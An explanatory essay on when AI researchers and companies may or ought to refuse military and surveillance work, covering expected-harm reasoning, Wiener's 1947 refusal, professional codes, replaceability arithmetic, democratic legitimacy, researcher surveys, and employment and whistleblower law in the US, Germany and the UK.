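A small or very unlikely harm can't oblige anyone to give up much, so the first questions are how grave the harm is and how likely. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-hundred chance of contributing to 150 deaths is 1.5 expected deaths, which is grave even though the harm will probably never happen.

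Discussions of military AI can now use reported figures instead of invented ones. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who wrote that xAI's Grok had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told a congressional hearing that the Pentagon had reported more than 3,000 targets in the first week, or about one every three and a half minutes. Hegseth has responded to such concerns by saying that "humans make decisions". Many officers work in parallel, so the pace alone doesn't prove him wrong, but it leaves less time to catch a mistake. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system selected the girls' school in Minab as a target, where American missiles killed more than 150 people.

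A researcher should compare the war fought with the system to the war that would have happened without it. An army that is going to bomb anyway may kill fewer bystanders if it has better information, and if she ignores this she will overestimate the harm she prevents by refusing. She should also consider whether faster targeting leads the army to bomb more.

It also matters how directly the researcher contributes to the harm. Her contribution is more direct when few decisions by other people lie between her work and the harm, and when she has fitted the work to the harmful use. An engineer who tunes a model to rank targets contributes directly, while the inventor of a better training method contributes a little to every use of it. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) think that even the inventor is involved. They borrow Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject"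 for somebody who supports or benefits from an injustice without directing it. They don't assign guilt, but they advise researchers to refuse military money where they can, including money for basic research. They cite a study of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found that some calls for basic research rewarded proposals for training students "for the defense workforce".

That is good evidence about what the funder wants. But a theorem still contributes less directly than a targeting tool, and a duty to refuse everything an army might one day use would rule out most of computer science. Small contributions still count, though. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. A researcher can't excuse herself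 just because her share is too small to notice, though a small share usually justifies a smaller sacrifice than resigning.

Whether a researcher is justified in refusing also depends on what she can know about how her work will be used. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) spent ten months investigating 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three leading computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They documented ties to military or surveillance work for 44 per cent of them. About 30 per cent of that group, or some sixty sponsors, did not disclose the ties publicly, so a researcher could not have learned of them from the sponsors' own publicity. Knowing about a tie also gives her little evidence of what a company would do with a particular model.

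A researcher has a duty to ask how her work will be used, and the duty grows with the possible harm. She can put written questions to the buyer, search public contracts and consult the databases of arms and surveillance companies that Garcia and Katirai used. If she has asked and had no reason for suspicion, she is hardly to blame for a use that nobody could have foreseen. The case is different when the buyer won't answer or secrecy rules prevent it from answering. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April 2026 argued that classified uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* (2026). A researcher who accepts such terms has to judge the deal by everything it permits, giving most weight to the uses the buyer has fought to keep open.

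An earlier promise can create a duty to refuse even when the expected harm is small. It is the only one of the five conditions that can justify refusing by itself.

Finally, a researcher should find out whether a narrower deal is possible. If she objects to one use out of twenty, she has no reason to refuse the other nineteen. A narrower deal would also win over some of her colleagues. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, a survey of AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that around 40 per cent became more willing to do Pentagon-funded work if it was defensive or came with stronger commitments to safety and privacy. Limits on use are only worth agreeing if she could detect a breach and respond to it. If the buyer rejects even a limit it claims not to mind, she has some reason to suspect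 that it plans to cross it.

Some researchers also lose more by refusing than others, as Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out. A tenured professor can turn down a grant with little risk, while a foreign student may need it to stay in the country. A heavy enough personal loss can excuse someone for accepting work she would otherwise have to refuse, though it doesn't make the work harmless. Missing out on a very high salary is not a heavy enough loss to excuse her.

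### Wiener's letter of 1947

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist working on controlled missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of an out-of-print paper that Wiener had written for the National Defense Research Committee, the government's wartime research body. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his answer in January 1947.

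In his letter *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) acknowledged the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks. But he thought that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He argued that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He believed guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He didn't want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to consider who he shared his ideas with.

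He refused to supply the paper but told the company to ask the government, which owned it. He admitted that the company could get his material with enough effort, so his protest was only "pro forma". But the difficulty of obtaining the paper gave him an occasion to raise the question in public, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make up their own minds. He also said that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

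Wiener's case meets most of the conditions. The harm was grave, the paper dealt with the buyer's problem, and the buyer had stated its purpose. But he was wrong that guided missiles could protect nobody, because the US Army had been developing one to shoot down bombers since 1945. He might have offered to help with air defence alone, as he had in the war, although the mathematics of steering a missile is much the same whatever the target.

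James Fenwick, who wrote for the American socialist paper *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but attacked its logic. In *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) asked whether Wiener would have to suppress all new results, since nobody can tell which ones an army will find useful. He also asked how anyone could object to missiles while accepting the bombing of cities from aircraft. He thought it unfair to blame the generals, because scientists, Einstein among them, had drawn the military's attention to the atomic bomb.

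Wiener can answer the first point. A named company with a missile project poses a very different risk from an unknown future reader, and a researcher can refuse the company without withholding work from future readers. The second point is fair, but someone who has been inconsistent about bombing can fix that by objecting to both kinds. The history of the bomb, if anything, supports Wiener, since it shows how much a few scientists' choices can matter.

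Fenwick's more serious objection was that research had become collective and that only big business and government could pay for it. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in wartime research contracts. Fenwick considered one man's refusal "a brave but utopian gesture" against money on that scale. A year later, in the passage of his book *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener came close to agreeing. He wrote that he and his colleagues could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying would only leave the techniques to the most irresponsible engineers. He hoped instead to inform the public and keep his own work in fields far from war.

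### What the professional codes require

Computing has two large professional bodies with codes of ethics, and neither code settles when a member must refuse. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code in 2018. Members must avoid harm. If a system is meant to cause harm, those responsible must ensure that the harm is ethically justified and kept to a minimum, a test that a weapon can pass. The ACM also asks members to report signs of risk and accepts that they may have to go outside their organisation if its leaders do nothing, but it warns that careless reporting also does harm. The code is more specific about personal data, which members should not use for a new purpose without the person's consent.

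The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose members include many AI researchers, revised its code of ethics in 2020. Under the code, members promise to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, to protect privacy, and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach.

Neither code mentions weapons or explains whether "the public" includes civilians in a country that one's own government is bombing, so an engineer at a missile company and an engineer who refuses to work there can both claim to follow the codes. Enforcement is also weak. The ACM can expel a member, but she needs no licence to keep writing software. The codes are most useful inside a company, where an employee who cites a published professional duty is harder to dismiss as merely having private scruples.

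### If somebody else will do the work anyway

According to the replaceability argument, refusing changes nothing because another seller will step in. This is a claim about numbers, so we can calculate with it.

Let h be the harm to expect each year if the researcher supplies the system, and T the number of years the buyer would use it. If she refuses, the buyer finds a substitute with probability q, after a delay of d years. The substitute's system causes expected harm s each year, which will be higher than h if the substitute has weaker safeguards. Then:

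- expected harm if she supplies = hT
- expected harm if she refuses = qs(T − d)

On these figures alone, refusing prevents harm when the first amount is larger than the second. The numbers below are invented and cover five years, with harm measured in arbitrary units.

| | h | q | d | s | Harm if she supplies | Harm if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce substitute, equal safeguards | 10 | 60% | 1 year | 10 | 50 | 24 |
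| Ready substitute, weaker safeguards | 10 | 95% | 3 months | 15 | 50 | 68 |
| Ready substitute, but she must drop her safeguards too | 15 | 95% | 3 months | 15 | 75 | 68 |

Refusing roughly halves the harm when another researcher would be hard to find, but increases it when a careless one is ready to step in. Then a researcher who cares about the victims has a reason to take the job.

The last row matters most for any-lawful-use terms. The buyer, the substitute and the delay are the same as in the row above, but now the buyer insists that the researcher supply the system without her safeguards. Her version is then as harmful as anyone else's, so refusing again prevents a little harm. More generally, refusing can never increase the harm in this calculation if s is no greater than h, because q is at most 1 and the delay can't be negative. The replaceability argument therefore favours supplying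 only if a conscientious supplier keeps some control over the use, and an any-lawful-use term takes much of that control away.

The buyer's chance of finding a substitute also depends on what other people do. If three other companies could do the work and each has an even chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 87.5 per cent. If a public refusal makes them more reluctant, so that each has a 30 per cent chance of accepting, the buyer's chance falls to 66 per cent. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), workers were trying to spread such reluctance in February 2026, when two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their own companies to refuse as well.

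OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon that same day, so for Anthropic the chance of a substitute turned out to be 1 and the delay was short. The remaining unknown is how the substitute's safeguards compared. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) relayed a report that Altman had told his staff the day before that OpenAI would push for the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If a refusal leads the next seller to ask for limits it would otherwise have skipped, the refusal lowers s and achieves something even though the buyer got its system.

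The formula leaves out the good that the system does, which should reduce both h and s. It also treats a harm the researcher causes as equal to one she fails to prevent. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) challenged that assumption with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A colleague offers to find him a job in a laboratory that develops them, and points out that the other candidate would pursue the work with more zeal. If only the outcomes count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning was missing something important, because George would have to set aside the convictions his life is built on whenever somebody else's plans made that useful.

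Many people will feel that George is allowed to refuse, but fewer will feel that he has to. The fact that someone else would do the work can weaken or defeat a duty to refuse that rests on preventing harm. It doesn't weaken the permission to refuse, and arguably strengthens it, because a buyer who can easily find someone else loses little when one researcher declines. It also doesn't release anyone from a promise. A doctor who has promised confidentiality can't justify selling a patient's file by saying that a hacker would have got it anyway.

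### May a private firm say no to an elected government?

The best argument against a refusal by a large company is that voters can remove a government that fights a bad war, but they can't remove a company's chief executive. If a few AI companies decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out, they exercise a public power that nobody gave them. They might next use it in a way that people who support refusal today would hate, such as refusing to supply a government that wanted to defend an ally. Some opponents of the military deals accept part of this argument, as Khlaaf did when she spoke to The Intercept. Critics like her want public law to set the limits, rather than the buyer or the seller.

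The argument is stronger against control than against refusal. A supplier overrides an elected government's decision if it secretly builds a limit into a model or switches the model off in the middle of an operation. If it openly declines before signing, the decision stays with the government, which can buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask the legislature for a power to compel supply. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia go further than open refusal in one sentence, where they suggest that researchers who can't avoid military funding look for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective direct action. Their examples elsewhere are mostly open, such as petitions and strikes. It would be a bad mistake to read "sabotage" as hiding flaws in a system, because hidden flaws would deceive the people who rely on it and give the Pentagon good reason for the fear of manipulation that the Washington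 court accepted.

The democratic argument is strongest when the legislature has debated a use and approved it. It is weaker when the law doesn't cover the use and an official has decided instead, or when secrecy keeps voters from judging. According to Mother Jones, a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov found that only 8 per cent of Americans had heard a lot about the military's use of AI in the Iran war. The argument is also weaker for some of the people who build these systems, because American voters can't give foreigners living abroad a duty to help their army. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed one of them, Sofia Liguori, an Italian living in London who objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

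Most Americans don't regard a company's limits as undemocratic. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline. Of these, 67 per cent thought companies had a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagreed, and 79 per cent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 47 per cent of voters sided with Anthropic, 31 per cent sided with Hegseth and 21 per cent were unsure. The question described Anthropic's rules as meant to prevent misuse, which may have increased support for the company.

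Public support for AI weapons also depends on whether a rival is building them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll of 3,128 US adults in spring 2025, in which 39 per cent supported developing AI weapons and 53 per cent did so if another country was building them. None of these majorities gives a company authority over the army, but they make it hard to claim that a company always goes against the public when it defies the Pentagon.

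An individual researcher can justify refusing more easily than a company can. She controls no supply that an army depends on, so her refusal cannot amount to a veto. Even states that conscript soldiers often excuse conscientious objectors, and a researcher who was never conscripted has at least as strong a claim to refuse.

### Staying in order to have influence

Someone who dislikes a contract may decide that she can do more good by staying than by leaving. This influence-from-inside argument is sometimes true. CSET found that among AI professionals who felt positively about Pentagon-funded work, the ability to influence the department was a compelling benefit. For the argument to hold in a particular case, several things have to be true of the person making it:

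- She takes part in the decision or has the ear of somebody who does, and the decision is still open.
- She wants a specific change, such as an audit clause, and can tell whether she got it.
- She is willing to use her influence when it costs her something, including by leaving.
- She could not achieve as much from outside, for example by advising legislators.
- The good she can expect to do outweighs what her work adds to the harm.

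The last of these is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher's work adds 2 units of harm, and she hopes to prevent a decision that would cause 50. If her chance of success is 5 per cent, she prevents 2.5 units on average and should stay, but at 3 per cent she prevents only 1.5 and should leave. Nobody can measure her own influence that precisely, and her salary gives her a reason to overestimate it.

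She can guard against this by writing down, before the decision, what result she expects and by what date, and giving the note to a friend who doesn't work there. If the date passes and the contract has no binding limit, she should lower her estimate. Google's classified agreement is a discouraging example. Some of the company's executives had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons and hundreds of employees objected, yet the leaked terms contain only "should not". These executives and employees may have prevented something worse that outsiders never heard of, but the same could be said after any outcome, so it is weak evidence that they had influence.

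People with little power can also have good reasons to stay. A junior engineer may need the income or want to keep a safety team going. Those reasons can justify her choice even if she doesn't influence the company's direction.

### What AI researchers think about military work

A researcher's refusal to do a kind of work is more likely to make a difference if most of her colleagues also refuse, because a replacement is harder to find. Surveys give some idea of how many would refuse.

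*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. When asked how government funding for AI should change, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. However, the replies date from June and July 2024, before the Pentagon's contracts with the leading laboratories and the war in Iran. More than three quarters came from universities and research organisations, whose staff are not the people Hegseth's terms affect most.

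The earlier surveys are dated, but their questions dealt more directly with refusing. In 2020 CSET questioned 160 AI professionals in the United States about Pentagon-funded projects and found that 38 per cent felt positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and less than a quarter negative. They preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones, but the battlefield example involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, and no question dealt directly with autonomous weapons. That omission matters. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the survey with one by the research institute RAND, whose respondents were mostly willing to work on Pentagon projects but uniformly uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised.

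*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one per cent said that if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly in that case.

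People find it easier to say in a survey that they would resign than to resign. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. By the first evening, it had just over 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, so the Google signers made up less than 0.1 per cent of its staff. That figure is no better a measure of opinion than the 31 per cent, because most Alphabet employees don't build AI, many had perhaps not seen the letter, and signing carried a risk. Taken together, the surveys suggest that a buyer will find plenty of researchers willing to work on office software or logistics, but fewer willing to build weapons that choose their own targets.

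### Deciding the speech-model case

The three researchers ought to refuse the security firm's offer as it stands. Their promise to the volunteers is reason enough, since the volunteers have not released them from it, and the ACM's rule on using personal data also supports refusing. The firm can't appeal to the democratic argument, because nobody elected it. The researchers also can't justify selling as a way to gain influence from inside, since they would have none once the firm had the weights.

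If all 4,000 volunteers, the clinic and the funder agreed to the sale, only the strangers' interests would be left to consider. Recognition would be a nuisance for most of them, but it could be a disaster for the woman who phoned the newspaper or for someone hiding from a violent husband. The researchers would contribute directly to any such harm, because they would be handing over a working model and agreeing to omit the one filter that stands in its way.

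The researchers don't know what the firm intends, but its demand is evidence. Suppose one buyer in ten wants such a model in order to identify people. Nine in ten of those buyers would ask for the filter to be removed, and so would two in ten of the others, who find it a nuisance. Out of 100 buyers, 27 would then ask, and 9 of those would want to identify people. The demand therefore raises the probability that the firm wants to identify people from 10 per cent to 33 per cent. If the firm also turns down the narrower deal, in which it sends recordings to the researchers' server and gets back only an estimate of illness, the probability rises further.

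The replaceability argument against refusing is strong here because companies already sell software that recognises speakers. If the firm has a 95 per cent chance of buying an equally harmful product within two months, refusing reduces the expected harm over five years by only about 8 per cent. For identification alone, the researchers would be free to refuse but would hardly have a duty to give up 3 million dollars.

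Other sellers probably can't offer a single model that both recognises a voice and detects whether the speaker is ill. An insurer or employer could use it to learn that someone has a disease they have told nobody about. If a substitute would take two years to build and has an even chance of appearing, refusing prevents 70 per cent of the expected harm over five years. On those figures, the researchers ought to refuse unless the firm accepts the narrower deal, even after every volunteer has agreed.

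## What the law protects when an individual refuses

The three speech researchers can turn down the security firm at little legal risk, because they have signed nothing. An engineer who already works for such a firm takes a greater risk. If her manager tells her to remove the filter from a speech model and she refuses, no court will order her to do the work. But the firm may be able to dismiss her, and in most of the United States it doesn't need to give a reason.

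### Before signing, halfway through, and on the payroll

A researcher who promised confidentiality in order to see the offer has to keep that promise even before signing. If she assured the buyer that she would sign, and it spent money as a result, an American court might make her pay under promissory estoppel, the doctrine that helped the newspaper source Dan Cohen.

A contractor who stops midway breaks her contract unless it lets her leave. Suppose she agrees to adapt a model for $80,000 and stops halfway, after the buyer has paid her $40,000. If the buyer then pays someone else $60,000 to finish, it has spent $100,000 on work that should have cost $80,000. She owes the buyer the extra $20,000, and possibly more for losses that the delay foreseeably caused. A clause letting either side leave on 30 days' notice would have saved her the money. Her moral objection is not a defence, but she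 would usually have one if the work were illegal, because courts will not enforce a promise to commit an unlawful act.

An employee seldom owes damages for refusing, but she can lose her job. Most American employees work "at will", which means either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Most European countries require the employer to have a good reason to dismiss someone, but refusing a lawful instruction within the job often counts as one.

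### Unlawful work and lawful work

The law commonly protects employees who refuse to break the law, but seldom those who refuse lawful work they think is wrong, and most cases depend on this distinction. An employer has little ground to complain when an employee refuses to commit an offence, but a company would be hard to run if every employee could veto lawful work.

An employee who objects to an any-lawful-use term is usually objecting to lawful work, because the contract doesn't require anyone to break the law. To get protection, she has to connect a particular task with a particular legal rule, and on a classified network she may never learn what the task was. The US Constitution doesn't help her much either, because the First Amendment does not restrain a private employer. Anthropic could rely on the Constitution because the government was punishing the company.

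A sale can be unlawful for the seller even if the buyer plans nothing illegal. If a European university ordered an engineer to hand over the speech model, and the sale breached data-protection law, an engineer who refused would be refusing unlawful work. Her legal position would be stronger than that of a Google engineer who objects to target selection, although many people would find target selection more disturbing.

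### Grace Pierce and the infant drops

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the case of a researcher who refused lawful work. Grace Pierce joined the drug company Ortho in 1971 and became one of its directors of medical research. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop.

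In March the rest of the team decided to go ahead anyway, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. Pierce objected in writing, and in May she told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. At a meeting in June she gathered that the company thought poorly of her and would demote her. She resigned the next day and sued. Ortho asked for judgment without a trial, so the court assumed in her favour that the dispute over loperamide was the only reason she lost her job.

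The judges created a new right for employees, though they decided that Pierce could not use it. An employer may not dismiss somebody for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from a statute, a regulation, a court decision or sometimes a professional code of ethics. An employee who proves her case can recover damages, including punitive damages if the case is serious. If she can't identify a specific mandate, the employer may dismiss her "with or without cause".

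Pierce lost partly because she had called saccharin controversial but had not claimed that it was harmful. Her work could not have hurt a patient at that stage, because Ortho could not test the drops on anybody until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed its application, which the company had not yet filed. The court thought the Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid laboratory research. It feared that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. The majority wrote that she was free to refuse but had no right to keep the job if she did.

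Justice Pashman accepted the new rule but dissented because he thought Pierce deserved a trial under it. He quoted four sets of standards for medical research, among them the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, which tell doctors not to run experiments they believe unreasonably dangerous. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them. A researcher who objects to a project should therefore cite the most specific rule she can find as early as she can.

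An AI engineer could distinguish her case from Pierce's. The majority relied heavily on the FDA, an independent agency that would review Pierce's work before it reached any patient. No comparable agency reviews a targeting model before an army uses it, so the engineer can argue that her refusal is the last safeguard she knows of. But she would still need a clear mandate of public policy, and the computing codes are a poor source of one because they don't mention weapons.

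New Jersey has since widened the protection through its Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986, which covers an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that she reasonably believes conflicts with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment. According to FindLaw, an employee named Maw sued under the act after her company dismissed her for refusing to sign an agreement not to work for competitors. The state's highest court ruled against her in 2004 because it considered the dispute a private one about her terms of employment. For claims that still rest on Pierce's case, under the model instructions published by New Jersey Courts, the judge tells the jury which policy counts as a clear mandate, and the jury decides only whether the employer dismissed the employee for a reason related to it.

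### The German doctors and the market for a war drug

Nine years later, Germany's Federal Labour Court approached a similar refusal differently. In a commentary on the judgment, *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, Kort (1990) classed it as a case about conscience and protection against dismissal. Two doctors worked in research for the German branch of Beecham, a British drug company, which was developing a substance to suppress nausea, chiefly for cancer patients. According to an internal paper, the market would grow significantly if the drug could also treat or prevent radiation sickness, including that caused by a nuclear war.

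The doctors refused to work on the drug because they feared that armies would use it to keep irradiated soldiers fighting, and that generals with the drug might be more willing to consider nuclear war. The company insisted that it was developing a medicine for the sick, and dismissed the doctors. Two lower courts upheld the dismissals.

The Federal Labour Court set those judgments aside. German law lets an employer decide which tasks an employee performs within her contract, but the employer has to use that power fairly. Because the constitution protects freedom of conscience, the employer must take account of a serious conflict of conscience that the employee has explained. Judges may ask whether the conflict is real and deeply felt, but not whether her moral view is correct. It therefore didn't matter that the drug was legal, useful to patients and only remotely connected with war.

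The employer's interests also count. The court asked whether the employees should have expected such a conflict when they took the job, whether the company urgently needed these particular people, and whether it had to expect many more refusals. Even if the company could not assign them to work on the drug, it could dismiss them if it had no other suitable work for them. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to establish whether it had any.

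The German rule gives an employee who objects on grounds of conscience a strong claim to different work, but not a right to keep her job. The court applied similar reasoning in 2011 to a Muslim shop assistant who refused to work in a department store's drinks section. GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal* stresses that refusing a task one has agreed to perform may justify dismissal. But the judges also asked whether the store could have given him other work, and they returned the case to the lower court.

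More recently, a Munich tram driver lost a case based on freedom of conscience, according to WSWS (2026), a socialist site that took his side. The argument against him apparently included the "disproportionate additional effort" that accommodating him would cause the tram operator.

If an employee of an AI company in Germany refused a task, the outcome could depend on whether she should have expected such work. A researcher who joined Google in 2019 could cite its published ban on weapons work to argue that she had no reason to expect military tasks. That argument would be harder for someone who joined after Google dropped the ban in February 2025. A large laboratory would also struggle to show that it had no other work for the employee, because it has many other projects.

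### Statutes that protect speaking up

Most modern statutes protect an employee who reports wrongdoing, but only some also protect one who refuses to take part in it. The table compares four statutes and one bill that matter to AI staff.

| Law | Who can use it | What it protects | Main remedies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Reporting a suspected breach of law to a public body or to a manager with authority; refusing to take part in a breach | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation | In force |
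| California's SB 53, whistleblower part | Employees of frontier developers who handle critical safety risks | Reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Court orders, legal fees | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal) | Employees and contractors, past and present | Reporting AI-related breaches of federal law or serious dangers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | A bill, with no sign that it has passed |
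| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Reporting breaches of the AI Act | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff | Disclosing crimes, legal breaches and dangers to health or safety | Compensation with no upper limit | In force |

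Section 1102.5 is the most useful of these to someone who refuses, because it expressly protects refusing. An employee who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke the law, but the part on refusing applies to an activity that "would result in" a violation. An engineer who is wrong about the law is therefore in more danger if she refuses than if she reports. If her employer punishes her within 90 days of a protected act, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it.

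SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, in practice the largest laboratories. It protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The reported danger must involve a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a kind the act lists. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

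SB 53 fits the Pentagon dispute poorly for two reasons. It covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who adapts a model for a customer may fall outside it. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. An employee who fears that the Pentagon's lawful but reckless use of a model will kill many people can't rely on that definition.

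The proposed federal act would cover more people, including contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

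Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code already protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report a breach of law connected with a contract, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to Congress and the department's inspector general, among others, but not to a newspaper. The statute has exceptions for intelligence work, so anyone with a security clearance should see a lawyer before saying anything.

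The EU directive covers an unusually wide group, including self-employed contractors and people whose job has not yet started. They can report internally or to an authority, and they can go public in some cases, such as when the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. Once an employee shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. But the AI Act does not apply to systems that companies supply solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so this legislation too leaves out the work that many objectors care about most.

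#### What British staff can claim

British law gives more protection to someone who discloses a danger that breaks no law. Under the Employment Rights Act, a worker is protected if she reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, among other failings, a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not involve a crime or occur in Britain. An employee who told her managers that a targeting model repeatedly misidentified schools as barracks would have a good argument for protection. If her employer dismissed her for it, she could claim unfair dismissal from her first day in the job, whereas an ordinary claim requires two years' service, due to fall to six months in January 2027. She could also ask a tribunal, within seven days of the dismissal, to order her employer to keep paying her until the hearing.

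The act protects disclosures of information, so she would need another legal ground if she declined to work on the model without disclosing anything. Health-and-safety law might help if the danger were immediate. Otherwise her best hope is the Equality Act 2010, which forbids employers to discriminate against people for their philosophical beliefs.

The courts have interpreted "belief" quite broadly. Prinsley (2026), in *Ruling that David Miller was wrongfully dismissed by University of Bristol*, reported that in August an appeal tribunal upheld an academic's claim over his anti-Zionist beliefs. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal rules professor's anti-Zionist beliefs are legally protected*, the judgment did not give such beliefs blanket protection. The law also distinguishes holding a belief from acting on it at work, such as by refusing an assignment.

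A former Google DeepMind engineer is testing these rules. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reported that the engineer, who remains anonymous, had brought a tribunal claim for unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment and discrimination on grounds of the belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. The engineer had distributed flyers and emails about the company's sales to the Israeli military.

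Google disputes the account. According to NDTV's *AI Engineer Says Google Fired Him After Protest Over Israel Deals*, the company concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. If the tribunal finds that he resigned, he will have to show that Google drove him to it. Even if he wins, the case may not settle much about refusing work, because he was protesting against contracts rather than refusing a task.

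### Contract terms that make refusing expensive

A person with a good legal claim may still keep quiet because of what she has signed. **Confidentiality terms** forbid an employee from revealing the company's secrets, often indefinitely. She can usually say broadly why she left, but the convincing details, such as what the buyer asked for, are likely to be confidential. US law lets her share trade secrets in confidence with a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not with a journalist. Disclosing classified information is a crime.

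Shares further raise the cost of refusing. Suppose an engineer is granted $1.2 million in shares when she is hired and earns them evenly over four years. If she resigns after 18 months, she keeps $450,000 worth and gives up $750,000. She normally loses the same amount if the company dismisses her for refusing an assignment, so it can put heavy pressure on her without making a threat.

The engineer could also have lost the other 450,000 dollars under the exit papers that OpenAI used until May 2024, unless she signed a promise not to criticise the company (a **non-disparagement clause**). Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in a second article that some leavers had only seven days to sign and that the company could exclude them from the sales in which staff cash in their shares. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. When OpenAI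 dropped the condition, it also released former employees from the promise, except those to whom it had made the same promise in return.

That July, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get permission before talking to regulators and to give up the rewards the law offers for tips. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. Federal rules already barred companies from obstructing reports to the Commission, so the alleged terms would have been unenforceable, but an employee who didn't know that might still have obeyed them.

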